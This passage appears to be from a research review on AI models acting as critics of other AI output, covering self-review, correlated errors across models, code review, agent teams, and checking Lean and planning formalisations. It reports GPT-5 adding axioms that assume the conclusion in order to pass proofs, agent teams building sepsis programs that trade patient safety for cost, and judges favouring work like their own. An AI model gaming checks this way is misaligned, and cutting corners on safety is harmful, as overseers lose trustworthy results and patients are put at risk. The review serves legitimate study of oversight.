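The most recent results come from *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each model had to choose the best of four designs for a computer system, using a simulator that contained a deliberate error. The error made the simulator recommend the wrong design on half the problems, but its recommendation was still right on the rest. Each model then reviewed its choice without being told whether it was correct.

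GPT-6 Astra corrected 14 of its 21 wrong choices and changed only 1 of its 153 right ones to a wrong one, which raised its accuracy from 88% to 95%. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 wrong choices but changed 15 right ones to wrong ones, so its accuracy barely rose. Across all 13 models, the review corrected 19% of wrong choices and changed 4% of right ones to wrong ones, and 12 of the models improved.

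Not all of this improvement came from reconsidering alone. The review prompt included a hint missing from the first prompt, asking the models to name any flaw in the simulator that mattered. The models could also open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol read the faulty code before its first choice in only 4% of conversations, but by the end of the review in 80%. When Hwang and colleagues told three of the models at the start to read the simulator's code and check it against the system's description, this did not consistently improve their choices after the review. GPT-5.6 Sol got 119 of 174 right instead of 110, but the other two did slightly worse. The researchers did not compare the review with a second independent attempt.

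GPT-6 Astra's gain is harder to dismiss, because it had read the faulty code before making its first choice in every conversation. In 20 of its 21 initial mistakes, it rejected a correct recommendation after identifying the simulator as flawed or raising other doubts. All 14 of its corrections reversed one of these rejections. The review helped mainly by leading the model to withdraw objections, unlike the reviews of 2023, which had mostly led models to invent them.

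## Is another model a better critic than the author itself?

Another model is usually a better critic than the author model, because it misses fewer of the author's mistakes. The benefit is limited because models from different developers often make the same mistakes, and more accurate models seem to share more of them. In teams of AI agents, mutual review did not reliably make the work safer, and giving one agent responsibility for the whole result helped more.

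### Three ways to separate critic and author

The simplest way to separate the critic from the author is to run the same model in a fresh context that contains the finished work but not the reasoning that produced it. Developers can also use a different model, from the same company or another one.

A model that reviews its own work in a fresh context is no longer committed to its original plan. It may also help that the work no longer looks like the model's own, since the models in the previous section rejected false claims more readily when someone else seemed to have made them. But the model still has the same gaps in knowledge and the same habits of reasoning.

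*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that tries to write proofs for open mathematical problems. When the model wrote a proof and checked it in the same session, it tended to accept its own argument. Early versions moved the check to a separate call to the same model, but that call still often missed subtle flaws. The paper doesn't report how often either problem occurred.

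The team then made the checks more independent by giving the critic only the problem and the finished proof. The checks are also more specific, as the critic now compares the proved claim with the original problem word by word, looks up each cited theorem, and checks that the parts of the argument fit together. If the proof passes, another agent checks it step by step.

QED can combine models from three companies, but in its five successful projects the same model wrote and checked each proof. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the critic accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17 verdicts. A model can therefore check its own proofs well in a fresh context when the checks are strict. But 17 is a small sample, and even if 16% of accepted proofs were wrong in the long run, 17 sound ones in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The paper also does not report how many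 of the 197 rejected proofs were sound.

A different model from the same company may have information that the author lacks, particularly if it is larger or newer. But companies tend to reuse training data and methods, so the two models are likely to miss many of the same flaws. A model from another company has less training in common with the author, although nearly all developers train on much of the same public text.

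Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared Google's text-unicorn with palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. When both were wrong on a multiple-choice question, they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

### How much a second critic adds

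Suppose two critics each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If the second critic also misses half of the flaws that the first one missed, both miss 10%. In general, the share that gets past both is

m · s,

where m is the first critic's miss rate and s is the share of those misses that the second critic also misses.

If the two critics share half of their misses, the second catches 80% of all flaws but only 50% of those the first missed, so together they miss 10%. A weaker but more independent second critic would be better. If it missed 30% of all flaws, independently of the first, the pair would miss only 6%.

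One advantage of using critics that make the same mistakes is that they also share some false alarms, so together they reject fewer sound outputs. If two critics each wrongly flag 10% of sound outputs and developers reject anything either one flags, they lose 19% of sound outputs when the false alarms are independent and 10% when they overlap completely.

| | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
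|---|---|---|
| Flaws that both critics miss | 4% | 10% |
| Sound items that at least one critic rejects | 19% | 15% |

To estimate s, a team can collect flaws that its first critic missed and count how many a candidate second critic catches. The candidate's overall score is not enough to estimate s.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used results from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by the AI company Hugging Face.

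| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |
| Extra agreement if the models share a developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Extra agreement if both are one standard deviation above average accuracy | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

On Helm, high accuracy was associated with much more agreement between models than a shared developer was. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, a shared developer mattered slightly more than accuracy, and a shared base architecture was associated with another 7.6 points of agreement. When 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, the more accurate ones also had more closely correlated errors.

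Models can easily share more wrong answers than random guessing would produce, because some wrong options are tempting to almost anyone. For a team choosing critics, though, the size of this overlap matters more than its cause.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Without the adjustment, two very accurate models would look similar simply because both are usually right. The measure, called CAPA, is

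κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, the average probability that the two models would choose the same option. It uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options, so a confident choice counts differently from a near tie. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. For questions with k options, and models that are right with probabilities a and b, it is

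c_exp = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1).

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. For example, two models might choose the same option on 80% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time, c_exp is about 65% and κ is 0.42. If each is right 90% of the time, c_exp is about 81% and κ is −0.07, which means they agree slightly less than independent models would.

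Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, sorted into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group, so that related models would not inflate the result. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, but the two studies are not fully independent, because both used Hugging Face's leaderboard. Mistakes in the answer keys could account for part of the pattern. When an official answer is wrong, two accurate models may both give the right one, and this is scored as a shared error. Such questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve.

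Both studies mostly tested older models on multiple-choice questions. If two models choose the same wrong option, that is only indirect evidence that they would overlook the same gap when critiquing a long proof.

### Reviewing one's own answers and other models' answers

A more direct test is to have models judge their own answers and those of others. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, did this with 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They measured how useful a critic is to an author model as

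gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − author's accuracy.

This is roughly how much accuracy would rise if the author kept producing new answers until the critic accepted one. Suppose the author is right 60% of the time and the critic accepts 90% of the right answers. If the critic also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, 82% of what it accepts is right, a gain of 22 percentage points. If the critic shares more of the author's mistakes and accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain is only 9 points.

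Gains were smallest when models reviewed their own answers and largest when they reviewed answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Critics also accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions resembled their own.

Lu and colleagues count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, both from Alibaba, as separate families, so the results do not isolate the effect of the developer. The comparison also favours strong critics when they judge outputs from outside their own families, because the author models there were often weaker. Weaker models make more errors for a critic to catch, and probably more obvious ones.

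Lu and colleagues suspect that another reason for the small gains from self-review is that some models already check their work unprompted. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Training in reasoning made the Qwen models worse at rejecting their own wrong answers but better at reviewing solutions from other model families.

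As with self-correction, gains were largest on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles. On factual questions, another model helps only if it has learned the fact.

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models by having them review solutions and then write corrected ones. Each model reviewed its own answers (self-critique) and an even mix of right and wrong solutions from a pool of open models (cross-critique). The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on eight sets of problems.

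| Model | First answer | After self-critique | After cross-critique, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 72B | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Self-critique lowered the scores of five of the six models, while cross-critique improved on the supplied solutions for all six. These results make cross-critique look better than it was. On GSM8K, for example, the models had got only 3–11% of the problems wrong, so self-critique had few errors to fix, whereas half of the solutions supplied for cross-critique were wrong. The supplied solutions also included some by Qwen2.5 72B, so that model was presumably reviewing some of its own work even in the cross-critique test.

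Four of the six models got fewer problems right after reading a supplied solution than when they solved the same problems alone (first column), although the difference for Llama was tiny. Apparently, a supplied solution can mislead a critic that could have found the answer itself. Cross-critique changed many right answers to wrong ones, particularly on specialist science questions.

OpenAI's o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, was also the only one that gained from self-critique. But its first answers on college mathematics scored only 20.1%, compared with 40–46% for the other models. Its score rose to 44.1% after it reviewed its answers. Part of its gain may have come from fixing the format of answers that the grading program could not read.

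### Critics that favour familiar work

Earlier studies had found that models favour their own output as judges, and Goel and colleagues found a similar bias towards other models that resemble the judge. They asked nine models to judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

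Kim and colleagues showed how shared errors can produce such a bias even if the judge has no preference for any style. They used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a judge accepted every wrong answer that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it got wrong. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same family, and underrated stronger ones. A critic that is weaker than the author could therefore raise false alarms on problems that the author can solve and the critic can't.

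### Who reviews AI-written code on GitHub?

Despite the evidence for using a different critic, AI coding products mostly review their own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million pull requests by AI agents, of which AI products reviewed 248,641. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

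How often an AI product reviews its own pull requests varies widely. Among pull requests with an AI review, Copilot reviewed 96% of its own, OpenAI's Codex reviewed 54%, and Claude Code reviewed fewer than 1%. Some of the difference probably comes from which review tools are built into each product.

Three of the four products with enough data left 58–65% more comments per pull request on their own code, and the fourth, Codex, left about the same number. If the products were lenient towards their own code, one might expect fewer comments on it. But a few pull requests with many comments accounted for most of the difference, and those changes may simply have been larger. The data also do not show which comments were correct or how many bugs the reviewers missed.

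Two products can run the same model, and one product can run several, so a different product does not always mean a different model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest an experiment that would avoid these problems. Researchers would insert known bugs into realistic pull requests and compare reviewers that use the author's model, a related model and an independent one.

The choice of reviewer matters more when nobody else checks the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that agents were the only reviewers for 59% of the agent-written pull requests in popular projects that had any recorded review. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

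### Critics inside teams of agents

Mutual review can also fail because each critic looks at only part of the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set and nobody else would cost about $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see how the agents would balance safety against cost, so the test does not directly measure how well they find hidden errors.

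Teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two other models.

The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. Work could not proceed until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat.

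Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file. Having a lead helped with three of the five models but gave uneven results with the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap.

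The same model did better when it worked alone, so shared blind spots cannot explain the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues had another model check the agents' transcripts for whether anyone tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams, which shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for these behaviours. The safety document barely affected testing, and seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious.

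In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Reviews again did not reliably close the gap, but differences in testing and fixing explained less of it. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points. A team therefore cannot assume that a setup that was safe on one task will be safe on another.

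The researchers also had teams of agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. They gave one agent authority over the proposal's ethics and placed it outside the usual chain of command. When the agents ran on Opus 4.1, teams with such an agent scored higher on ethics than an agent working alone.

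## Can critics tell when a formal statement does not say what was meant?

Critics catch most formal statements that do not say what was meant, but they also reject many good statements and seldom find everything wrong with a bad one. A computer can also test a formal statement without using another model, by trying sample values, searching for a counterexample or checking whether the assumptions contradict one another. Such tests have caught errors that every critic in a study missed, but they cannot detect that a true and consistent statement says something other than what was meant.

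### One theorem in three versions

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but it has no access to what the author meant. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, use a small theorem about subtraction as an example. With a shorter name, it reads:

```
theorem sub_add (n m : ℕ) (h : m ≤ n) : n - m + m = n
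```

The first bracket introduces two natural numbers, n and m. The second contains the hypothesis h, that m is no larger than n. The conclusion, after the last colon, is that subtracting m from n and then adding m back gives n.

Suppose a translator drops the hypothesis:

```
theorem sub_add (n m : ℕ) : n - m + m = n
```

Lean still accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so if n is 0 and m is 1, the left side is 0 − 1 + 1 = 1. Nobody can prove the new version, so trying to prove it would reveal the mistake. But if the author enters it as an axiom, Lean accepts it without proof or warning, and later proofs may depend on it.

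Now suppose the translator keeps h and adds a hypothesis that contradicts it:

```
theorem sub_add (n m : ℕ) (h : m ≤ n) (h₂ : n < m) : n - m + m = n + 7
```

No two numbers satisfy both hypotheses, so the theorem never applies to anything. Lean accepts a proof of it despite the absurd conclusion, because anything follows from a contradiction. With the original conclusion, the theorem would still never apply, and the problem would be much harder to spot.

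### How many valid statements are unfaithful?

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a valid Lean statement differs in meaning from the original. Eight systems translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The best was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2% of the agent's translations as well-formed, meaning that they compiled, but only 57.7% also received at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness from both critics, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

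Three people reviewed the 67 translations that compiled but failed this test, and by majority vote they confirmed that 54 were unfaithful. An expert also reviewed 70 translations that both critics had accepted and agreed that 67 were faithful. If that sample is representative, the two critics together caught about 91% of the agent's unfaithful translations and rejected about 9% of the faithful ones.

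Lean's error messages helped the agent write statements that compiled, but they also led to many of its unfaithful statements. A model that keeps revising until the errors disappear can end up with valid Lean that no longer states the theorem. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 wrote 54 statements that compiled, and the critics rejected 9 of them. With error messages as its only tool, it wrote 203 that compiled, and the critics rejected 76.

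Some of these errors are very hard to see. In one textbook statement, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The Lean version looks the same but is false, because Lean's main library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does not contain the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6. The human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

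### Adding mechanical checks to a critic

Mei and Douglas tested critics on 471 Lean statements about special functions, such as the gamma function, which are used throughout physics and engineering. Most came from their translation of an online reference work published by NIST, the US standards agency. Of the 471 statements, 289 were wrong.

| Method | Wrong statements accepted | Recall | Correct statements flagged |
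|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 90% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.5, 16 statements at a time | 45 | 84% | 13.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 72 | 75% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 with three further checks | 5 | 98% | 45.1% |

The last method flags a statement if any of its checks finds a problem, so its false alarms include those of every check. Each of the three further checks also misses certain kinds of error.

In back-translation, Gemini 3.1 Pro translates the Lean statement, with all comments removed, into plain English, and GPT-5.5 compares the translation with the original informal statement. Gemini never sees the original, so it cannot read the intended meaning into the code. But an accurate translation of contradictory hypotheses can still sound reasonable, so GPT-5.5 may miss the contradiction.

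In a numerical check, a program picks points where the statement should hold and calculates both sides of the equation. A wrong sign shows up at almost any point. But a Lean version that covers too few cases passes at every point the program tries, and if the Lean version fails only at isolated points, the program may never try them. The check can't handle definitions, limits or infinite sums. It also requires someone to have matched each Lean function with the right function in the arithmetic software.

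In the emptiness check, a program first tries some trivial proofs. Then, if the theorem already has a finished proof, the program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tests whether the proof still works. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict one another. The check also flags legitimate statements that are true by definition. On another set of problems, 10 of its 11 flags on statements labelled correct were false alarms.

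In one case, only the emptiness check caught the error. The reference work lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in order of distance from the origin, but the Lean version ordered them by real part. In the region concerned, some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero comes first and no such list exists. The hypotheses were therefore contradictory. Every language-model critic accepted the statement, and its proof compiled.

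The critics caught inserted flaws much more often than other flaws. Mei and Douglas made 160 of the wrong statements by altering correct ones, and nearly all of the other 129 were errors that had arisen during the translation work. Their detailed results imply that GPT-5.5 caught 97% of the altered statements but only 82% of the others, while Opus 4.6 caught 93% and 53%. The combined method caught 127 of the 129, but the comparison favours it because the numerical or emptiness check had originally found 76 of those errors.

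In a library with fewer errors, the extra checks would raise more false alarms for each additional error they caught. If 50 of 1,000 statements were wrong and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, GPT-5.5 alone would miss about five errors and raise about 170 false alarms. The combined method would miss about one and raise about 430. Mei and Douglas consider false alarms generally acceptable because they have an AI agent fix the simple cases and pass only the difficult ones to an expert.

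### Defects in statements labelled correct

Some apparent false alarms were real errors. Mei and Douglas also ran their method on 351 statements from *Beyond Compilation*, using the published labels, which GPT-5.2 had assigned. The method flagged 38.4% of the 245 statements labelled correct. Experts reviewed these flags, found 61 real defects and judged 35 flags to be false alarms. If all the real defects are counted as correct detections, the false-alarm rate falls to about 19%.

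Of the 61 defects, 18 were translation errors. The other 43 were errors in the informal text that the Lean version reproduced. If a critic were asked only whether the two texts match, it would be right to accept those 43, and by that standard the false-alarm rate would be about a third. But someone about to rely on a formal statement needs to know about both kinds of error.

The numerical check was especially good at finding false source statements. It flagged 41 statements labelled correct, and all 41 had real defects. One of them claims that for any suitable function f, there is a constant C such that

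|1 − (a₀ + a₁z + … + aₘzᵐ)| ≤ C·|z|ᵐ⁺¹,

for every m and every z in the unit disc, where the a's are the coefficients of f's power series divided by f(0). If f is the exponential function and m is 1, the left side is |1 − (1 + z)| = |z|, and the right side is C·|z|². As z approaches zero, |z|² shrinks faster than |z|, so no constant works. All the language-model critics accepted this statement. As judges of the translation they were right, but none of their explanations mentioned that the claim was impossible.

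Statements from research projects also had many defects. Mei and Douglas checked 621 statements from six projects, including the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody had labelled these statements, so they treated them all as correct. The method flagged 373, and the reviewers found 205 defects, 184 of them in the translation. They did not grade the defects by severity.

### Evidence from the proof checker

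Che and colleagues asked whether Lean could provide more reliable evidence than a critic. Their tool searches for a counterexample to a statement and tries to prove that the statement's hypotheses are contradictory. It also removes each hypothesis in turn to see whether the theorem still holds. They compared this evidence with the verdicts of an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, on about 1,500 labelled statements.

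The critic judged 84.5% of the statements correctly and caught 87% of the unfaithful ones. On 143 graduate-level statements, however, only 40 of its 78 flags were correct. Evidence from Lean produced 8 flags on the same statements, 7 of them correct.

In that comparison, the evidence was better than the critic only on precision. The critic found 40 flawed graduate-level statements, while the evidence revealed 7. Over the whole collection, the evidence revealed 8% of the unfaithful statements, or 5% if an unneeded hypothesis does not count as a flaw. Most unfaithful statements were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the informal text, which can be detected only by comparing the two.

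Precision also depends on the share of statements that are flawed. About 60% of the whole collection was unfaithful, and at that share precision was 87% for the critic and 88% for the evidence. The published figures imply false-alarm rates of about 20% for the critic and 1.7% for the evidence, but precision was similar because the evidence also found few of the real flaws. If only 5% of statements were unfaithful and the rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 19% for the critic and 20% for the evidence.

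A lower share of flawed statements can explain only part of the critic's poor precision on graduate-level mathematics, because the critic also flagged faithful statements more often than usual. At least 40 of the 143 statements were unfaithful, so at most 103 were faithful. The critic flagged 38 of the faithful ones, a false-alarm rate of at least 37%, far above its average.

Counterexamples and contradictions are the strongest evidence. The labels disagreed with only two of the 47 flags based on them. Both of those flagged statements are false when n is 0, a case that the reference version excludes, so the flags had identified a real fault. Flags of this kind stay reliable even when flaws are rare, because anyone can check a counterexample. Removable hypotheses are weaker evidence, since eight of the ten apparent false alarms were harmless extra conditions in faithful statements.

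Giving the evidence to the critic did not make its verdicts more accurate, because the critic had already flagged most of the statements the evidence counted against. Letting a counterexample or contradiction overrule the critic instead changed seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

### When authors improve faster than critics

Zhang and colleagues later had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the same 227 textbook statements, with GPT-5.2 as the only critic. GPT-5.2 accepted each model's translations of 83% of the statements, compared with 21% of its own translations made without tools. It rejected 54 of the two models' translations that compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with access to Lean, then reviewed those rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors.

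This can happen even if GPT-5.2 has not become a worse critic. Zhang and colleagues point out that flaws become rarer as author models improve, so an unchanged critic's precision falls and a larger share of its objections are to good work.

The count of 4 is uncertain because the two-model review missed about one error in six in a trial on human-labelled translations, and because Opus 5.5 reviewed some of its own work in the main test. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, so the newer models' true error rates are unknown. But GPT-5.2 certainly graded some translations inconsistently. It gave different grades to the two translations in each of nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent, and in another comparison it gave essentially identical translations grades of 10 and 2.

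### Finding every defect

Critics' overall verdicts have become quite accurate, but their lists of defects are still incomplete. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 460 formal statements, along with the informal originals and the surrounding text needed to interpret them. The models had to match each part of the original with the corresponding part of the Lean code and mark every mismatch.

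GPT-6 Astra's markings led to the right overall verdict 93.1% of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the flawed statements, and in only 4.5% of those with two or more defects. So an author who fixed only what it marked would usually still have a flawed statement.

Part of the shortfall comes from how strict the task is. Models often matched one long passage with another where the annotators had split the text into several parts, so a model might have noticed a problem without marking it precisely enough. But repeated attempts did not help much, and on average a model missed nearly two-thirds of the defects in all three attempts.

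Many defects depended on something outside the statement. One textbook, for example, defines F early on as either the real or the complex numbers, but a Lean version of a later theorem covered only the complex numbers. Nobody could identify that error from the theorem alone. Across the models, about three-quarters of these context-dependent defects went unmarked, even though the models had the relevant text.

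In a second test, Feng and colleagues removed the surrounding text. For 85 statements, this made it impossible to tell whether the Lean version was faithful, and the models had the option of saying so. GPT-6 Astra did so in only 28.2% of these cases and gave a definite verdict on the rest. When the researchers supplied text that settled the meaning one way or the other, it judged both versions correctly 96.9% of the time. It could therefore apply either reading, but it usually failed to notice that it needed more information.

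### Statements about everyday subjects

Translating everyday language into a formal language gives a model more freedom than translating mathematics, because no standard library defines the terms. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic problems from English into Lean. The models had to define their own terms, write the premises as axioms and try to prove the conclusion.

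Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether the translations were faithful. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found that it had missed six subtle errors, such as a translation that used the wrong relation. It had also wrongly flagged formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct ones.

In one case that the critic missed, the conclusion was about "a design by Max", and DeepSeek-R1 translated "by" as a relation called "Adores". In another case it missed, the premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule linking Tokyo to those Olympics, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as if it already named the event, which made it identical to the conclusion. The model's reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

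When the same model did the translation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no sign that it systematically distorted the translation to make the proof succeed. The models usually reported failure instead. In another set-up, the model first wrote the axioms and then had to prove the conclusion without changing those axioms. GPT-5 added axioms at the proof stage in 107 runs, and in more than half of these it assumed the conclusion. An automatic comparison of the two versions revealed the additions, so no critic was needed. That comparison cannot reveal a mistranslation in the first stage, which Kim and colleagues see as a possible gap in guaranteed safe AI.

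### Round-trip checks of legal rules

Another way to test a translation is to translate it back and check whether the meaning has changed. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A model translates each rule into a logical formula, the formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A program called a solver then checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.

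The formulas matched for 45% of the traffic rules and 62% of the wildlife rules with Claude Opus 4.6, and for 61% and 67% with GPT-5.2. A mismatch shows that at least one step changed the meaning, but the first formula may still be right.

One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the solver's verdict:

| Round trip | Faithful | One detail wrong | Seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
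| Formulas matched | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Formulas did not match | 8 | 3 | 0 |

If a mismatch counts as a rejection, the check rejected 3 of the 4 flawed formulas but also 8 of the 21 faithful ones. The sample is too small to give precise rates and contained no serious errors.

The method is poor at catching omissions. Suppose a rule says that drivers must stop for a school bus unless a barrier divides the road, and the first formula leaves out the exception. An accurate translation back into English leaves it out too, and so does the second formula. The two formulas then match, so the method misses the error, and more accurate later steps make this more likely. Mei and Douglas avoid this problem by comparing the back-translated English with the original text.

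Amrollahi and colleagues also had a model diagnose each mismatch and repair the step it identified as the cause, for up to three rounds. Afterward, the formulas matched for 79% to 86% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. But the repairs were designed to make the formulas match, and matching formulas are not necessarily faithful. A small language model that compared the English texts still found substantial differences in about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched.

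The wording of the prompt strongly affected which step the critic blamed. GPT-5.2 blamed the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. The researchers had instructed it to check the steps in order and stop at the first failure. When they removed that instruction from the prompt, the share for traffic rules fell from 84% to 9%, counting only the first diagnosis of each rule. Having Claude diagnose GPT-5.2's mismatches raised the final share of matching formulas from 83% to 91% for traffic rules and from 79% to 95% for wildlife rules.

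The rules that no repair method could fix often had exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on another quantity. Software specifications have these features too. Clover, an earlier system that Amrollahi and colleagues describe, applies a related test to programs by checking whether a program, its written description and its formal annotations agree.

### Reviews that go out of date

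A statement that has passed review can change its meaning without any change to its text. Che and colleagues give the example of a function called clamp, which forces a number x into the range from lo to hi:

```
def clamp (lo hi x : ℤ) : ℤ := max lo (min hi x)
```

Suppose a programmer or an AI agent rewrites the right-hand side as `min hi (max lo x)`. The two versions agree when `lo` is no larger than `hi` and differ otherwise. For example, `clamp 5 0 7` changes from 5 to 0. In the researchers' example file, every proof still works and the theorems look the same, but several now refer to a different function.

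ProofPatch therefore records each approved statement with every project definition it depends on. If any of them changes in a way that Lean cannot confirm is harmless, the tool sends the statement back to the reviewer. Che and colleagues tested this on 229 real edits to Lean's mathematics library, treating all 12,898 theorems in the edited files as already reviewed. The tool sent back 118 theorems, including 78 whose text had not changed. A reviewer who looked only for edited statements would have missed those 78.

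## Can critics find errors in planning models, simulations and statistical models?

The newest critics find most of the errors researchers insert into planning models, and can spot where a simulation's input file contradicts the engineer's request. But in the few tests that include sound models, critics also object to many of those or pass them to a person. A statistical test can filter out most false alarms, but only where data exist from the situation the model describes.

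A formal world model can be wrong in two ways. It can contradict its description, as when an engineer asks for a layer of sealing rock and the model contains a porous one. It can also match its description but misrepresent the world, for example because the real rock has a crack that nobody knew about. A critic can find contradictions by comparing the model with its description, as critics of Lean statements do, but it needs outside knowledge or data to find errors that the model and description share.

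### Planning models

A planning model lists the actions available to a robot or other agent and what each one changes. Most researchers write these models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, give an example in which a robot moves around a grid and unlocks doors. In simplified form, one of its actions reads:

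```
(:action unlock
  :parameters (?here ?door ?key)
  :precondition (and (at-robot ?here) (conn ?here ?door)
                     (locked ?door) (holding ?key))
  :effect (and (open ?door) (not (locked ?door))))
```

The robot must be in a place connected to the door, the door must be locked, and the robot must be holding the key. Afterwards the door is open and no longer locked. A program called a planner then searches for a series of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal.

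If the author model leaves out `(holding ?key)`, the file is still valid PDDL, but the planner will find plans in which the robot opens doors without a key. Each plan is correct according to the PDDL file, but a real robot would stop at the first locked door.

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues had GPT-4 write planning models of 41 actions for a household robot, a delivery network and changing tyres. The models contained 59 errors, 53 of them in the household model. Three of the 59 were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions or effects. For example, the action for picking up an object did not account for other objects stacked on top of it, although the planning model included an action for stacking objects.

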